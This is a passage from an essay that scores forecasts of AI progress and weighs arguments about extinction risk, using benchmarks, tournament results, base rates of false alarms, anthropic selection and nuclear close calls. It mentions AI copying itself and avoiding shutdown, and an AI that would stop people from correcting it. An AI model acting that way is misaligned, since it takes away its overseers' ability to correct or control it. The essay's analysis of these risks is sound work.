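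| Measure | At the time of the forecast | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research tasks (RE-Bench; 1 is a human expert's level) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Software repairs (SWE-bench Verified) | 55%, then 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Hacking exercises (Cybench) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Computer use (OSWorld) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| Very hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 41% |
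| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call computers or technology the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The table gives two starting figures where OpenAI's o3 raised the record around the time of the survey, which made some of the forecasts easier. Even so, forecasts by people whom critics might call alarmists were about right on three of the five benchmarks and too low on the other two. Their revenue forecasts were far too low, partly because the starting figure was out of date, but they overestimated how worried the public would become. Those who expected human-level machines by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected them later.

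Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reaches a similar conclusion about 18 months of forecasts. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and only the heads of AI companies mostly overestimated it, though slightly. Todd has a stake in this conclusion because he had argued in March 2025 that human-level AI might well arrive by 2030, but he says his own forecasts also underestimated progress.

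### Two Millennium Prize Problems

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each for solutions to seven famous problems, and by 2025 mathematicians had solved one. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked experts how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help solve, another. The median expert said 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. For 2030, a quarter of the experts said at least 50% and another quarter said 10% or less.

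AI solved two of the Millennium Prize Problems within about a year. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), which contains a proof by one of its models that the equations for the flow of fluids can break down. On 20 November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is about 17 million lines of code, and MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that two organisations that support the proof-checking software endorsed it the next day.

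These results don't refute a forecast of 60% by 2040, which correctly rated the outcome more likely than not. The shorter-term forecasts are a better test, but the question's rules complicate it. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that a problem counts as solved only when the Clay Institute says so, at least two years after publication. A solution therefore had to be published by the end of 2025 to count by 2027. So the experts' 10% for 2027 will almost certainly count as too high, although AI had solved two of the problems by then.

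The 2030 question is still open. The Clay Institute took more than seven years to accept the one earlier solution, and in its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) it defends its "unhurried" process. If it accepts either proof by the end of 2030, Mayland's forecast of 40% will get a log score of 0.92 and the median expert's forecast of 20% will get 1.61 (lower is better).

Some experts gave low numbers because of the two-year rule, so a low number doesn't always mean the expert had a low opinion of AI. Others gave reasons that have turned out to be wrong. Several thought AI would need an entirely new design, and one quoted the Clay Institute's president, who said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about the problems. Many also relied on the base rate of one solution in 25 years, which implies roughly an 18% chance of another within five years, but that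 rate came from human mathematicians working without modern AI.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, did much better on timing. In January 2025 he said that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, perhaps within a year and a half. A rival company produced the first solution 20 months after he spoke. Mayland treated Hassabis's statement as his most important evidence, while most of the experts with low forecasts ignored or dismissed it.

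Forecasters on Metaculus gave only slightly higher probabilities than LEAP's experts. The user isinlor (2020) asked in *Next Millennium Prize Problem solved by AI* whether a machine would solve the next Millennium Prize Problem, and the crowd's forecast was 38% at one point. In Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), 17 forecasters gave a 26.5% chance that an AI working independently would solve one before 2030, with the solution published in a peer-reviewed journal.

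### Forecasts that were too high

People have expected AI to advance much faster than it did, especially in the field's early decades. In 1958 the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but no computer beat the champion until 1997. In 1965 Simon wrote that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man could do.

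The best-known recent example came in 2016, when Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make modern AI possible, said that people should stop training radiologists because it was obvious that AI would do better than them within five years, or perhaps ten. Hospitals are still hiring radiologists. Hinton later said he had meant only image analysis and had been wrong about the timing. Radiologists also talk to patients and advise other doctors, so even a correct forecast about reading scans would not have shown that the job was about to disappear.

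The AI Forecast Ledger (2026), a website that grades prominent predictions about AI, had settled five by September 2026. It graded only one as correct, a forecast that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the Olympiad by 2025. Hinton's was one of the four misses. The others all came from company heads and concerned 2025:

- Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected AI to be writing 90% of code.
- Elon Musk expected AI to be smarter than any human by the end of the year.
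- Sam Altman of OpenAI expected AI agents to join the workforce.

Altman had written only that agents "may" do so, which no outcome could prove wrong. Some forecasts for 2026 are not yet due. Amodei, for example, said that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027, so his forecast could still come true in 2027.

A success rate of one in five doesn't necessarily contradict Todd, because the site collects the most publicized predictions, which come mostly from the people Todd also found too optimistic. Modest forecasts, such as a slow rise in a benchmark score, rarely make headlines. Todd's rule for company heads' forecasts is to assume that whatever they expect in six months will take six to 18 months. That works for forecasts that are a few months too early, but it would not have been enough to correct Herbert Simon's.

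### Forecasts of harm

A forecaster can correctly predict what AI will be able to do but misjudge the damage it will cause. For AI to help cause an epidemic, someone must want to cause one, get access to the system and succeed in the laboratory, and other people must fail to stop them. Each step depends on things that no benchmark measures.

Very few forecasts of harm from AI have been scored, and none concerned a catastrophe. The closest examples in Epoch AI's results are forecasts of the risk levels that OpenAI would assign to its own models. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise the level for cybersecurity from low to medium, a 65% chance that it would do the same for models' ability to act on their own, and a 30% chance that it would raise the level for biological, chemical and nuclear weapons from medium to high. All three happened. The average Brier score was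 0.26 on the modern scale, about what a forecaster would get by answering 50% each time.

Forecasters guessed too low on weapons, mainly because they doubted that AI would give much help to people with only basic training. But these levels describe what a company thinks its models could help someone do, and they can rise without anyone being hurt. When OpenAI first applied the high level to a model, in July 2025, it called this a precaution and said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm.

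The same problem limits what we can learn from the 2025 study of biological risk. The typical respondent badly underestimated AI's abilities, not realising that it could already match top virologists on a laboratory test. But the experts' estimates of the resulting risk haven't been tested yet. They thought such abilities would raise the annual risk of a major human-caused epidemic to 1.5%, and that protecting the most capable models and screening orders for synthetic DNA would bring it back down to about 0.4%.

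People who forecast AI's abilities well may not be as good at forecasting its social effects. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 forecasts were right about chatbots and agents but mostly wrong about politics and culture. Nardo thinks the future of AI will increasingly depend on politics and culture, where extending a trend line is much less useful.

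If so, forecasters' record of underestimating progress on benchmarks doesn't show that they also underestimate harm. But anyone who thought the risk was low because very capable AI was decades away should now think the risk is higher.

### Estimates of extinction

In the 2022 tournament, the median AI expert gave about a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* notes that the two groups differed by more percentage points on AI than on any other risk. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear war and pandemics, so some of the disagreement probably reflects a general outlook rather than a view of AI.

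The experts were not a representative sample. About 42% of them had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which takes extinction risks very seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts and a fifth of the superforecasters dropped out. If the experts who stayed were more worried than those who left, their median would be higher than the wider field's.

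Few people changed their minds, even though participants were rewarded for persuading others. Some participants blamed the format, which required them to argue in long written threads with people they knew only by username. One recalled often waiting more than a week for a reply, by which time he had forgotten his own reasoning.

More recent estimates fall within a similar range but concern a broader event. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that LEAP's experts put the chance of a catastrophe involving AI at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. If none occurs by 2030, that will be only weak evidence for their forecast over one of 3%, favouring it by about 1.03 to one.

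### Eight weeks of argument

In spring 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute gave people who disagreed about AI a better chance to persuade each other. It recruited 11 experts who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. Over eight weeks, they read, wrote and talked on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried expert spent 31. In this study, "existential catastrophe" meant extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover.

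The worried group's median estimate of the chance of such a catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% at the start to 20% at the end, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The arguments caused little of even this small change. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public had started to pay more attention to the danger after GPT-4 came out.

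Each side could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain their disagreement. Both also expected very capable AI. The median forecast in each group was about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. But the worried group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this by 2450. The sceptics started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly. The worried group started from the extinction of many large animals after humans arrived, and put more trust in long theoretical arguments.

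The two groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The worried group put the chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people's lives miserable at 40%, and the sceptics put it at 30%. Some sceptics regarded their own estimates for this century as alarmingly high, and one wrote that even a 1% risk was high.

The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. For a typical pair of opponents, the researchers expected the answer to narrow the gap between their forecasts by about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

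It's hard to find a question that would narrow the gap more, for a mathematical reason. Suppose one person puts the risk at 20% and another at 1%, and both think there is a 25% chance of some warning sign. If it appears, the first will go up to 35% and the second to 3%. If it doesn't, they will fall to 15% and about 0.3%. The gap will be either 32 points or about 14.7, and the average, weighted by the chance of each, is 19, the same as before. A question can be expected to narrow the gap only if people disagree about how likely the sign is, and these two groups disagreed little about the near future.

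### Short-run accuracy and fear of extinction

Short-run forecasting accuracy in the 2022 tournament does not settle the dispute. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the correlations between this accuracy and estimates of the long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

There could still be a connection, because a true correlation of 0.15 could easily go undetected with at most 169 participants, and 38 questions measure skill only roughly. But a simpler explanation is that the people most and least worried about AI gave surprisingly similar answers to 45 shorter-run questions. If both groups expect the same things to happen by 2025, neither can turn out to be more accurate about those years.

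In the tournament, people who were better at predicting other participants' answers gave lower estimates of extinction risk. This is weak evidence that the lower estimates are right, since someone can know what others think without knowing whether they are correct. However, a commenter on the institute's announcement pointed out that some forecasters with outstanding records, such as the team Samotsvety, thought AI was more dangerous than the average superforecaster did, though he admitted he was relying on a handful of cases.

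The experts predicted progress on AI benchmarks better than the superforecasters did, but this gives only limited support to their higher estimate of extinction risk. Someone who initially trusted the two groups equally would average the experts' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38%, putting the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at about 1.7%. Ignoring the superforecasters completely because of the benchmark results would raise that estimate only to 3%, far below the worried group's 20%. The experts may also have been right about the speed of progress but wrong about whether people can control the result.

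Many more of the tournament's questions will be settled in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, the result will favour the experts' view of how fast AI has developed by nine to one, but it won't show which group was right about extinction.

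## Whether past false alarms count against warnings about AI

Nobody can yet score a forecast of extinction from AI, so many sceptics judge it by what became of older warnings. They argue that people have said many technologies would destroy civilisation, that almost none did, and that the warnings about AI are of the same kind. They conclude that those warnings are probably wrong.

Mueller (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, adds AI to his list of failed warnings, which includes H. G. Wells's belief that the end of life was near and unavoidable, and the political scientist Hans Morgenthau's statement in 1979 that the world was moving "ineluctably" towards a nuclear third world war. The computer scientist Ben Recht compares forecasts about AI with those of famine and collapse in the 1970s, when computer models gave the forecasts an air of objectivity.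 Recht (2026), in *The Doom Franchise*, thinks charts and simulations now do the same for forecasts about AI. Yann LeCun, who used to run AI research at Meta, has compared the fear of AI with old fears about coffee.

### The strongest version and the weakest

In Palladium, Ben Landau-Taylor makes the most careful case for counting past false alarms against warnings about AI. He accepts that people should judge the reasoning behind each prediction of doom separately from the general pattern. But he argues that because the public has an appetite for such stories, an argument for doom can win many distinguished supporters even when it is missing important steps. That is a good reason to give little weight to the number of people who are alarmed, but it doesn't show which arguments are missing steps.

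Landau-Taylor thinks the gap in the argument usually comes between "possible in principle" and "soon". Victorian writers were right that industry would have stopped if the coal had run out in the 1860s, but it didn't run out. He finds the same gap in a 2020 report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra on when AI might transform the world. The report used a path she called "relatively unrealistic", chosen because it was simpler to analyse. But people can check forecasts of how soon AI will do particular things, and since 2021 most of those forecasts have been too slow. His doubts apply more strongly to the later claim that very capable AI would escape control and kill everyone.

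The coffee comparison is much weaker. One groundless fear shows only that fears can be groundless, which nobody denies. People who cite it may want to remind readers of many other groundless fears, but then they have to show that those outnumber the real dangers people ignored. Or they may offer it as one small piece of evidence, but then it matters how they found it, because anyone who looks for a failed warning will find one whether 10% or 99% of warnings fail.

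People who worry about AI sometimes make the same mistake. The computer scientist Stuart Russell often recalls that Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of atomic power in September 1933, and that Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction within a day. The story is a good reason not to call superhuman AI impossible, but it isn't evidence that such AI is likely. Experts are sometimes right when they call something impossible, as they were about perpetual motion.

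LeCun makes a better comparison, with the printing press, in the TIME interview *Yann LeCun*. He says that printing let people with bad intentions spread falsehoods, but its benefits were so large that society might want to live with such risks. He adds that this trade-off disappears if someone thinks the risk is existential, though he calls that "a big jump to make". So the comparison can help weigh AI's ordinary harms against its benefits, but it can't show that extinction is unlikely.

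### Who drew up the list

Many examples of old fears come from Pessimists Archive, a website that collects newspaper clippings about them. Its supporters fund it "in the name of encouraging and defending technological progress". The investor Marc Andreessen cited it in an essay arguing that AI will save the world. In an endorsement that Pessimists Archive reprints, the AI researcher Andrew Ng lists past alarms about electricity, bicycles, elevators and radio, and wonders whether warnings of extinction from AI will join them.

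People have seriously expected only a few technologies to destroy civilisation, and most of the examples date from after 1918. Worries about bicycles and elevators were mostly about injuries, morals or jobs. Landau-Taylor found no popular fear during the Industrial Revolution that new technology would destroy civilisation, although machines were changing the world faster than ever before. This counts against the idea that people predict doom from every new technology.

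A list of false alarms also leaves out the warnings that proved right. In 1925 the physiologist Yandell Henderson warned that lead in petrol would slowly poison the public, and that leaded petrol would be in nearly universal use before anyone noticed. He was right, and the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars stopped only in 2021. Doctors' early warnings about asbestos and tobacco were also right.

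Some warnings dismissed as false alarms were partly right. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, by James Lewis of the Washington think tank CSIS, describes alarm about AI as the latest in a series of panics that all proved wrong. One of his examples is a pundit's 2019 forecast that a new pandemic would quickly kill tens of millions of people. Lewis replies that COVID-19 killed 7 million over three years, but that figure counts only reported deaths. The World Health Organization estimated about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 alone. The pundit may have exaggerated the toll, but a terrible pandemic did begin within about a year.

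Some writers have gone further and defended the warnings that sceptics laugh at. Charles II of England tried to close the coffee houses in 1675 because people plotted and spread rumours in them. He gave up within days, and 13 years later his brother lost the throne. In July 1789, two days before the storming of the Bastille, a journalist outside a Paris café called the crowd to arms. Machines did put hand weavers out of work, and people did stop memorising long poems once they could write them down.

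These examples are also hand-picked. A sceptic can respond to the rulers who rightly feared coffee houses by naming preachers who wrongly announced the end of the world. Coffee houses also didn't destroy society, and most people now think the changes they brought were worth it. A fair test would take every warning of catastrophe published in, say, 1900, 1930 and 1960, and record who gave it, when the disaster was expected and what happened. No one seems to have done this. The review of 88 alleged false alarms came closest, but it started with cases that critics had already called false.

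### How closely AI resembles the other cases

Some of the people most worried about AI build it, whereas most of the people who feared trains and electricity did not build them. Digital Trends noted in 2023 that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio took the danger seriously, while Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them for the work behind modern AI, did not. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Fortune (2026) pointed out that more senior people had said much the same at least four times since 2023.

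AI developers know more than outsiders about what they are building, but they can have reasons to exaggerate. In May 2026, LeCun told people not to listen to chief executives, because they have a "vested interest" in making their products seem powerful (Fortune, 2026). He was talking about forecasts of mass unemployment, but the same motive could affect warnings of extinction. It is less likely to explain warnings from people who resign from AI companies, even if resigning gains them attention.

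Inventors and researchers have sometimes been wrong about the dangers of their own work. In 1974 leading biologists asked colleagues to pause some gene-splicing experiments because they might create dangerous microbes. The work resumed under strict rules, which governments later relaxed, and the feared epidemics did not happen. In 1986 the engineer Eric Drexler, who popularised the idea of molecular machines, warned that self-copying machines might consume the living world. Nobody has built any, and he later played down the danger of an accident. Nuclear physicists warned about nuclear weapons, and even Lewis says that nuclear war was a real threat to humanity's existence. These three cases are much more similar to AI than bicycles are, but they are too few to give a base rate.

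Older warnings also differ from warnings about AI in how the disaster was supposed to happen. The Pessimists Archive newsletter compares Paul Ehrlich with Eliezer Yudkowsky, the theorist who argues that superhuman AI would by default kill everyone, and calls both fatalists. Ehrlich was wrong about famine partly because shortages tend to correct themselves, as Simon argued. AI failures could also be corrected if they are small at first and costly to the companies responsible, which would then have time and reason to fix them. Yudkowsky expects no such chance, because an AI that had outwitted people wouldn't let them correct it. Whether Ehrlich's failure counts against Yudkowsky therefore depends largely on whether loss of control would be gradual or sudden.

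The mathematician I. J. Good suggested in 1965 that a machine better than people at designing machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". According to *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025), this idea has gone sixty years without empirical support. That is a fair reason to doubt it, but the absence of an explosion is little evidence about whether Good was right. He described what would happen once such a machine existed, and nothing close to one existed for nearly all of those sixty years.

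The same problem arises when people point out that companies keep releasing AI systems without a catastrophe. Bengio said in 2023 that the systems of the time were nowhere near threatening humanity, and LeCun agreed. Since both expected those systems to be safe in this respect, the lack of a catastrophe didn't support one's view over the other's. But people who warn about AI can abuse this defence by always saying that the next system is the dangerous one, a claim that can never be proved wrong. They should say in advance which system would change their minds if it proved harmless.

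Both sides can also choose a reference class that suits them. Sceptics compare AI with other new technologies, while some worried experts compare it with the arrival of humans among large animals. The political scientist Ryan Briggs compares warnings about AI with religious prophecy. In the comments on *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses*, a blog post replying to him, he says that the story of AI doom matches the story of a coming messiah closely enough to be "at minimum an exceptional coincidence". He also discusses the possibility that the danger is real but so strange that people describe it with stories they already know.

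Unlike prophets, many people who worry about AI give a probability. Morgenthau wrote as if war were certain, whereas Mueller describes the current claim about AI as a 10% chance of extinction within a decade. If ten people each gave a different, unrelated disaster a 10% chance, and all ten probabilities were correct, there would still be a 35% chance that none of the disasters happened.

### How much a warning should change the estimate

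Suppose that 1% of new technologies are catastrophically dangerous, and that experts issue warnings for 90% of the dangerous ones and 20% of the harmless ones. Out of 10,000 technologies, 100 would be dangerous, and experts would warn about 90 of them. They would also warn about 1,980 of the 9,900 harmless ones. A technology that experts have warned about would therefore have a 90 in 2,070 chance, or about 4.3%, of being dangerous.

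In this example, 22 warnings are false for every one that is true, so a sceptic could list many false alarms and hardly any correct warnings. Yet a warning raises the estimated chance that a technology is dangerous more than fourfold, and if experts raise no alarm, the chance falls to about 0.13%. Warnings can therefore deserve attention even when most of them are false, since false alarms are common mainly because harmless technologies far outnumber dangerous ones.

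The false-alarm rate makes a large difference:

| Share of harmless technologies that set off a warning | False warnings for each true one | Chance of danger after a warning |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.1 | 48% |
| 5% | 5.5 | 15% |
| 20% | 22 | 4.3% |
| 50% | 55 | 1.8% |
| 90% | 99 | 1% |

A warning is worthless only in the last row, where experts are as likely to warn about a harmless technology as about a dangerous one. To prove that warnings about AI are worthless, a sceptic would have to show that the same people, or people very like them, would have raised the same alarm if AI were safe. A list of false alarms can't show this, because it leaves out the harmless technologies that nobody warned about. Experts have introduced thousands of materials, machines and medicines without anyone predicting the end of civilisation, so the share of harmless technologies that attract such warnings must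 be far below 90%.

These numbers are invented, and the result depends just as much on the assumption that 1% of technologies are dangerous. The same warning raises the chance that a technology is dangerous to about 0.45% if one technology in a thousand is dangerous, and to 19% if one in twenty is. The historical record doesn't show which rate is right. Suppose a sceptic lists 50 feared technologies, none of which destroyed civilisation. At 95% confidence, that rules out only a chance above about 6% per technology, and it assumes that nuclear weapons are a danger that has passed.

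Repeated warnings are weaker evidence than they seem. If a second expert with the same record independently reached the same view, the 4.3% would rise to 17%. But people in AI companies read the same arguments and talk to each other, so Coxon's resignation added much less evidence than that to Hinton's and Bengio's earlier warnings. A warning can also be weaker evidence when well-informed people decline to join it, as LeCun has.

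### Records that only survivors can read

Some people reply to the sceptics that if a warning of human extinction had come true, nobody would be here to record it. Anyone alive sees a history without human extinction, however likely it was. In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue that estimates based on such a history understate how often deadly catastrophes happen.

Their simplest example is a gigantic volcanic eruption that has a 50% chance of happening in some period and that humanity would have a 10% chance of surviving. Out of 1,000 planets like Earth, 500 would have an eruption, and people would survive on 50 of those. People would also be alive on the 500 planets without an eruption, so 50 of the 550 planets with people, or one in 11, would have an eruption in their past. The true chance is one in two, so people who assumed that their own planet's past was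 typical could underestimate the danger by a factor of 5.5.

If *P* is the chance of the event and *Q* the chance that people survive it, the factor is

(1 − *P* + *PQ*) / *Q*.

With *P* still at 50%, the factor falls to 1.5 if people have an even chance of surviving and to about 1.06 if they have a 90% chance. It grows without limit as the chance of survival approaches zero. The effect weakens for disasters that leave survivors, because the survivors can record them. Most of the disasters on sceptics' lists would have left survivors. A famine that killed a billion people in the 1970s would have left more than two billion to write about it, so selection does not explain why Ehrlich's forecast failed.

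*Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* therefore goes too far in concluding that doomsday preachers may, for all anyone knows, be very good at their job. Even for disasters with no survivors, the reply faces a serious objection, because humanity's survival is itself evidence that deadly events are rare (Thomas 2024, *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*). Survivors tend to have seen unusually few eruptions, but a planet with frequent eruptions is unlikely to have survivors at all, and Thomas shows that the two effects cancel out.

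To extend the volcano example, suppose people look back over 11 such periods and find one eruption. They want to know whether the chance of an eruption in each period is one in two or one in 11.

| Evidence | Favours | By a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity survived all 11 periods | one in 11 | 281 |
| Given survival, there was one eruption | one in two | 3.9 |
| Both together | one in 11 | 72 |

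Someone who ignored selection and counted one eruption in 11 periods would also favour the lower rate by 72 to one. Ćirković and colleagues looked at what survivors should expect to find if they already knew the rate. Thomas addressed the problem that people estimating a risk face, which is what survivors should conclude about the rate from what they find.

Thomas argues that people can learn about risk from their own survival, even though they could not have observed the alternative. The argument uses an imaginary Martian who watches Earth from safety. She could have seen humanity die out, so nobody would object if she took its survival as a sign that eruptions are rare. A person on Earth who knows the same facts has no reason to conclude otherwise. A commenter on the blog post made a similar point with a coin and a tile that might change colour whenever the coin lands heads. Anyone who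 has counted the heads can estimate the coin's bias and ignore the tile.

Thomas acknowledges that part of his reply will be controversial. Philosophers disagree about what people should infer from their own existence, and some of their theories would give the Martian a different answer too. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom tried to avoid the problem in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* by using the age of the Earth. If some cosmic accident often destroyed whole regions of space, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before it struck. The Earth formed fairly late, which suggests that such accidents happen less than once in a billion years. This estimate doesn't depend on whether survival is treated as a lucky escape or as ordinary evidence.

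Thomas seems to be right about the volcano example, so the selection effect does little to defend warnings about AI. But his argument supports scepticism only where there is a long record. Humans have existed for about 200,000 years, which is strong evidence that natural dangers such as asteroids and volcanoes have only a tiny chance of wiping them out in any one year. There is no such record for AI, because humans have never lived with machines more capable than themselves.

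### Close calls in a clean record

If humanity had been very lucky, we should see signs of narrow escapes. A commenter on the blog post doubts that the selection argument applies to asteroids and volcanoes, because scientists know of few, if any, events that nearly killed everyone. The history of nuclear weapons has more signs of luck. Nobody has used one in war since 1945, but some of those 81 years were much more dangerous than others.

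On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped small explosive charges to force a Soviet submarine to surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By one officer's account, the captain ordered his crew to prepare the torpedo, and a colleague, Vasili Arkhipov, helped calm him down. Accounts differ on how close the captain came to firing it, and the story became widely known only in 2002. In November 1979, American warning screens showed a massive Soviet attack because data from a training exercise had got into the live system. Officers checked other sensors, which detected no missiles. In September 1983, Soviet satellites mistook sunlight on clouds for five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more missiles.

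A count of years without nuclear war treats 1962 like any other year. Close calls offer another way to estimate the risk, much as small leaks help engineers estimate the risk of a meltdown. Suppose there were four serious ones between 1945 and 2026:

| Chance that each close call led to war | Chance of getting through all four | Average risk per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 96% | 0.05% |
| 10% | 66% | 0.5% |
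| 50% | 6% | 2.5% |

The table depends mostly on its first column, the chance that a close call leads to nuclear war. Historians can count the close calls, but they can only judge this chance. Surviving four close calls rules out only a chance above about 53% per close call, at 95% confidence. Pessimists point out that in 1983 a great deal depended on the judgement of one man, Stanislav Petrov. Optimists reply that his superiors would also have had to believe the warning and decide to launch, and that in 1979 the other sensors worked as intended. Both may be right, because a system with several safeguards can still depend on luck when some of them fail.

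Close calls are also easy to cherry-pick. Researchers have searched the archives for frightening incidents, and some lists include faults that officers noticed within minutes and never took seriously. Other incidents may still be secret. Even so, the close calls make it hard to treat Morgenthau's fear as baseless. He was wrong to call the war inevitable, but the lack of a war doesn't show that the risk was negligible when he wrote, within a few months of the false alarm of November 1979.

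### Acting when the chance is small

Suppose a government can't tell true warnings from false ones and treats them all alike. With the 20% false-alarm rate, it has to respond to 23 warnings to catch one real danger. If a real danger would do $1 trillion of damage, and a $1 billion research programme would halve that, the government spends $23 billion on programmes for all 23 warnings and saves $500 billion. If it instead bans each technology at a cost of $100 billion, it spends $2.3 trillion to prevent $1 trillion of damage. The same false-alarm rate can therefore be low enough to justify investigating every warning but too high to justify banning everything that experts fear.

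Investigation can sometimes settle whether a warning is correct. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller wondered whether an atomic bomb might set fire to the atmosphere. His colleagues calculated how much energy the reaction would lose and concluded that it couldn't sustain itself, so they could carry on without asking how often earlier fears about explosives had come true.

Extinction would be far worse than $1 trillion of damage. A large enough imagined harm could still seem to justify anything, but mainly when the calculation counts people who might live in the distant future. Suppose someone says that a new paint has a one-in-a-trillion chance of killing all 8 billion people alive. The expected number of deaths is 0.008, so almost any benefit from the paint would outweigh it. If the calculation also includes ten thousand trillion possible future people, the expected number of deaths rises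 to 10,000, and a government that accepted this calculation could ban the paint.

The case for taking AI risk seriously doesn't depend on counting those future people. Even the median superforecaster's estimate, a 0.38% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, amounts to about 30 million expected deaths at today's population. Someone can reject all arguments from one-in-a-trillion chances and still think this risk deserves a serious response. The sceptic's best answer is to dispute the 0.38% estimate, as Narayanan and Kapoor do.

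A government can avoid acting out of fear by asking whether it would respond the same way to every warning with equally good support. It would then spend more on a danger when the evidence improved, not when someone described a worse disaster. Lewis worries that exaggerated fear of AI will lead to laws that hold back the economy and hurt poorer people most. That is a strong objection to costly restrictions based on weak evidence, but a much weaker one to funding research that might show whether the fear is exaggerated. A calculation settled Teller's concern that an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere, but none has yet settled the concerns about AI.
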